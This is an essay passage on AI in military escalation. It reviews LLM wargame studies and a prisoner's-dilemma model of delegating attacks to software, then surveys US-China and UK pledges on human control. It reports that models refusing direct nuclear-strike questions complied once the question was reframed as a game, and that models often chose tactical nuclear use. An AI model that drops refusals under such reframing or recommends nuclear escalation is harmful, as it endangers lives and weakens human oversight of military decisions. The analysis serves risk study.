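*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (August 2026) tests nine models in a contest between two invented nations over a resource called "oranium". In each round, both sides choose a level of pressure from 0 (doing nothing) to 10 (a nuclear launch). Only one side has nuclear weapons. The researchers vary only the language of the prompt, to test whether a model behaves differently in Japanese, for example. The most useful finding for armed forces is that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine played when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A refusal that disappears when someone rephrases the question is a weak safeguard in a planning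 tool, because staff routinely describe hypothetical attacks. The game is weak evidence of how often a model would recommend a launch in reality, since its rules reward a launch with certain victory.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports a more detailed experiment from King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced an intention, which did not have to match what they did. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, to represent an accident or a misunderstood order. The side that had the accident knew about it, but its opponent saw only the attack.

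The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident made an already extreme choice worse. Eight of the options were concessions, from minimal ones to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

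GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The deadline was a last turn, after which a losing side could not recover, and did not give the models less time to think. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so differences between scenarios may explain part of the result. The result is therefore evidence about leaders who believe that waiting means defeat, and only indirectly about speed. But fast weapons can produce that belief. A government that expects to lose its missile batteries in the first minute of a war has a strong reason to fire them before the war starts.

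The figures need some caution because the roles included a leadership with a high tolerance for risk, which may have encouraged aggression, and newer models may behave differently. No people played the same games, so we can't tell whether models escalate more than human leaders would. Payne cites an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who found models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

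Very little of this applies to software that finds howitzers in a drone's video, since an image-recognition program cannot decide to retaliate. It applies more to the tools that General Freuding wants for recommending countermeasures at German headquarters, if those tools are based on language models. Even then, a brigade's staff would be choosing between a drone and a rocket launcher, a much smaller decision than whether to surrender or start a nuclear war. A good test would be to give such a tool descriptions of a hundred ambiguous border incidents and count how often it recommends waiting.

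### Does competition leave a choice?

Advocates of speed can accept all these dangers and still argue that a country has to delegate decisions to machines because its rivals will. A game with two countries, A and B, shows when this argument holds. Each country can either keep people deciding on attacks or delegate these decisions to software. The first number in each cell is A's result and the second is B's, and higher is better.

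| | B keeps people deciding | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people deciding** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A delegates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B leaves decisions to people, A gets 4 by delegating and 3 by not delegating. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and 1 by not delegating. A does better by delegating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore delegate and get 2, although each would get 3 if neither delegated. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise not to delegate doesn't help by itself, because each country gains by breaking it.

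Repetition can favor restraint even here. If a country that delegates gets 4 once and then 2 in every later round, because its rival then delegates too, restraint is better as long as the chance of another round is always above one half. But the rival has to notice the delegation, and there may be no later round after a war.

Accidents change the game more thoroughly. Suppose they reduce the lone delegator's average result from 4 to 2.5. This could happen if there were a 10 percent chance of an accident that cost 15. A country whose rival keeps people deciding then does better to do the same, because 3 is more than 2.5. Mutual restraint is now stable, but so is mutual delegation, since a country that expects its rival to delegate still prefers 2 to 1. The outcome depends on trust. If $p$ is the probability that the rival shows restraint, a country should do so too when

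$$3p + 1(1-p) > 2.5p + 2(1-p)$$

which is true when $p$ is above two thirds.

Verification lowers that threshold. If a country had a four-in-five chance of discovering its rival's delegation in time to follow, its average payoff from misplaced trust would rise from 1 to 1.8. Restraint would then be the better choice whenever $p$ was above about 29 percent. Even imperfect verification can therefore be useful, which partly answers the objection that inspectors can't see a weapon's software settings.

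The example leaves out the accidents that happen when both sides delegate. These could be the worst accidents, because two automatic forces can react to each other's errors. If such accidents lowered the result of mutual delegation from 2 to below 1, restraint would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

Which version fits depends on the weapons and the conflict. Automatic defence against missiles in flight barely poses a dilemma, since two hostile ships can both have it and both be safer, as long as it fires only at real missiles. The prisoner's dilemma comes closest to a long war such as the one in Ukraine, where neither side trusts the other and both already attack constantly, so one more mistaken strike is unlikely to cause a major escalation. The version with accidents is more realistic for nuclear powers at peace, because saving a few seconds brings little benefit when nobody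 is shooting, and a mistaken attack could start a war.

The advantage of delegating may also be smaller than the example assumes. As in the earlier example with rocket launchers, the last cuts in reaction time add the least. A country that delegates gains much less against a rival with a fast, well-organised human process than against a slow rival. If the lone delegator's payoff were 3.2 instead of 4, accidents that reduced it by more than 0.2 on average would make mutual restraint stable.

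Nobody knows how much harm accidents between two automated forces would cause, because no such crisis has happened. Patriot missile batteries' attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003 suggest that the harm is not negligible, even when the enemy's weapons are simple. On this evidence, the claim that competition leaves militaries no choice but to automate is probably right for some weapons in a war already under way, but too sweeping for a crisis in which both sides still want to avoid war.

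Governments may still delegate in a game that would allow restraint because they expect the worst. A planner who takes the German military strategy's assumption of an unrestrained enemy literally sets $p$ at zero, which makes delegation the better choice in both the first and second games. If the rival's planners reason the same way, both sides delegate and each confirms the other's expectation.

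### What governments have promised

Political promises can raise $p$ if rivals believe them. The most important recent one came from Presidents Trump and Xi, who met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said AI, which he called "SI" for super intelligence, "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

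The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention military decisions. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control, but presents this as his view, not as something the two men agreed. Neither government put the understanding that Bessent described into a written statement after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither has explained how it would work.

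Even if both sides accept Bessent's wording, it restricts very little. A president who orders an air campaign is a human involved in a major military action, even if software then chooses every target. The wording also leaves out small actions, such as shooting down a single drone, and a flash war would probably start with one. "Human control" is just as loose a term. China's narrow definition of autonomous weapons, which Breaking Defense also describes, would let its government regard almost any weapon that someone can shut off as under human control.

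Xi and President Biden had made a narrower and firmer promise earlier, in November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House statement quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). The agreement took a year of hard diplomacy, according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026). Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of the game with harmful accidents, which may be why the two governments could agree on them first. Each can see that a mistaken launch would be a disaster for both, even if it doesn't trust the other very much.

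CNAS argues that China and the United States could also agree on measures to prevent accidents without putting unrealistic limits on military technology. They took a first step in September 2026, when they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports. In Payne's simulation, the opponent couldn't know that the attack was an accident. Such a channel could help by letting a government explain that a drone had malfunctioned. But the explanation has to arrive before the other side's weapons respond, so the channel is of little use if both sides have set their weapons to respond within seconds.

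A binding agreement with inspections looks unlikely for now. Trump warned at the Shenzhen talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The UN negotiations on autonomous weapons ended the same month without a commitment to binding rules.

Britain has proposed a broader agreement. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain wants to agree during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists what it would cover:

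- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

In a flash war, people would lose the ability to notice a failure and step in. But Burnham is concerned with advanced AI systems that might improve themselves without human direction, and the announcement doesn't mention weapons. The compact could still help indirectly if armed forces bought models that outside experts had tested. To restrain escalation, the compact would need a military section that gave people enough time to step in, and the United States, China and Russia, all G20 members, would have to accept it.
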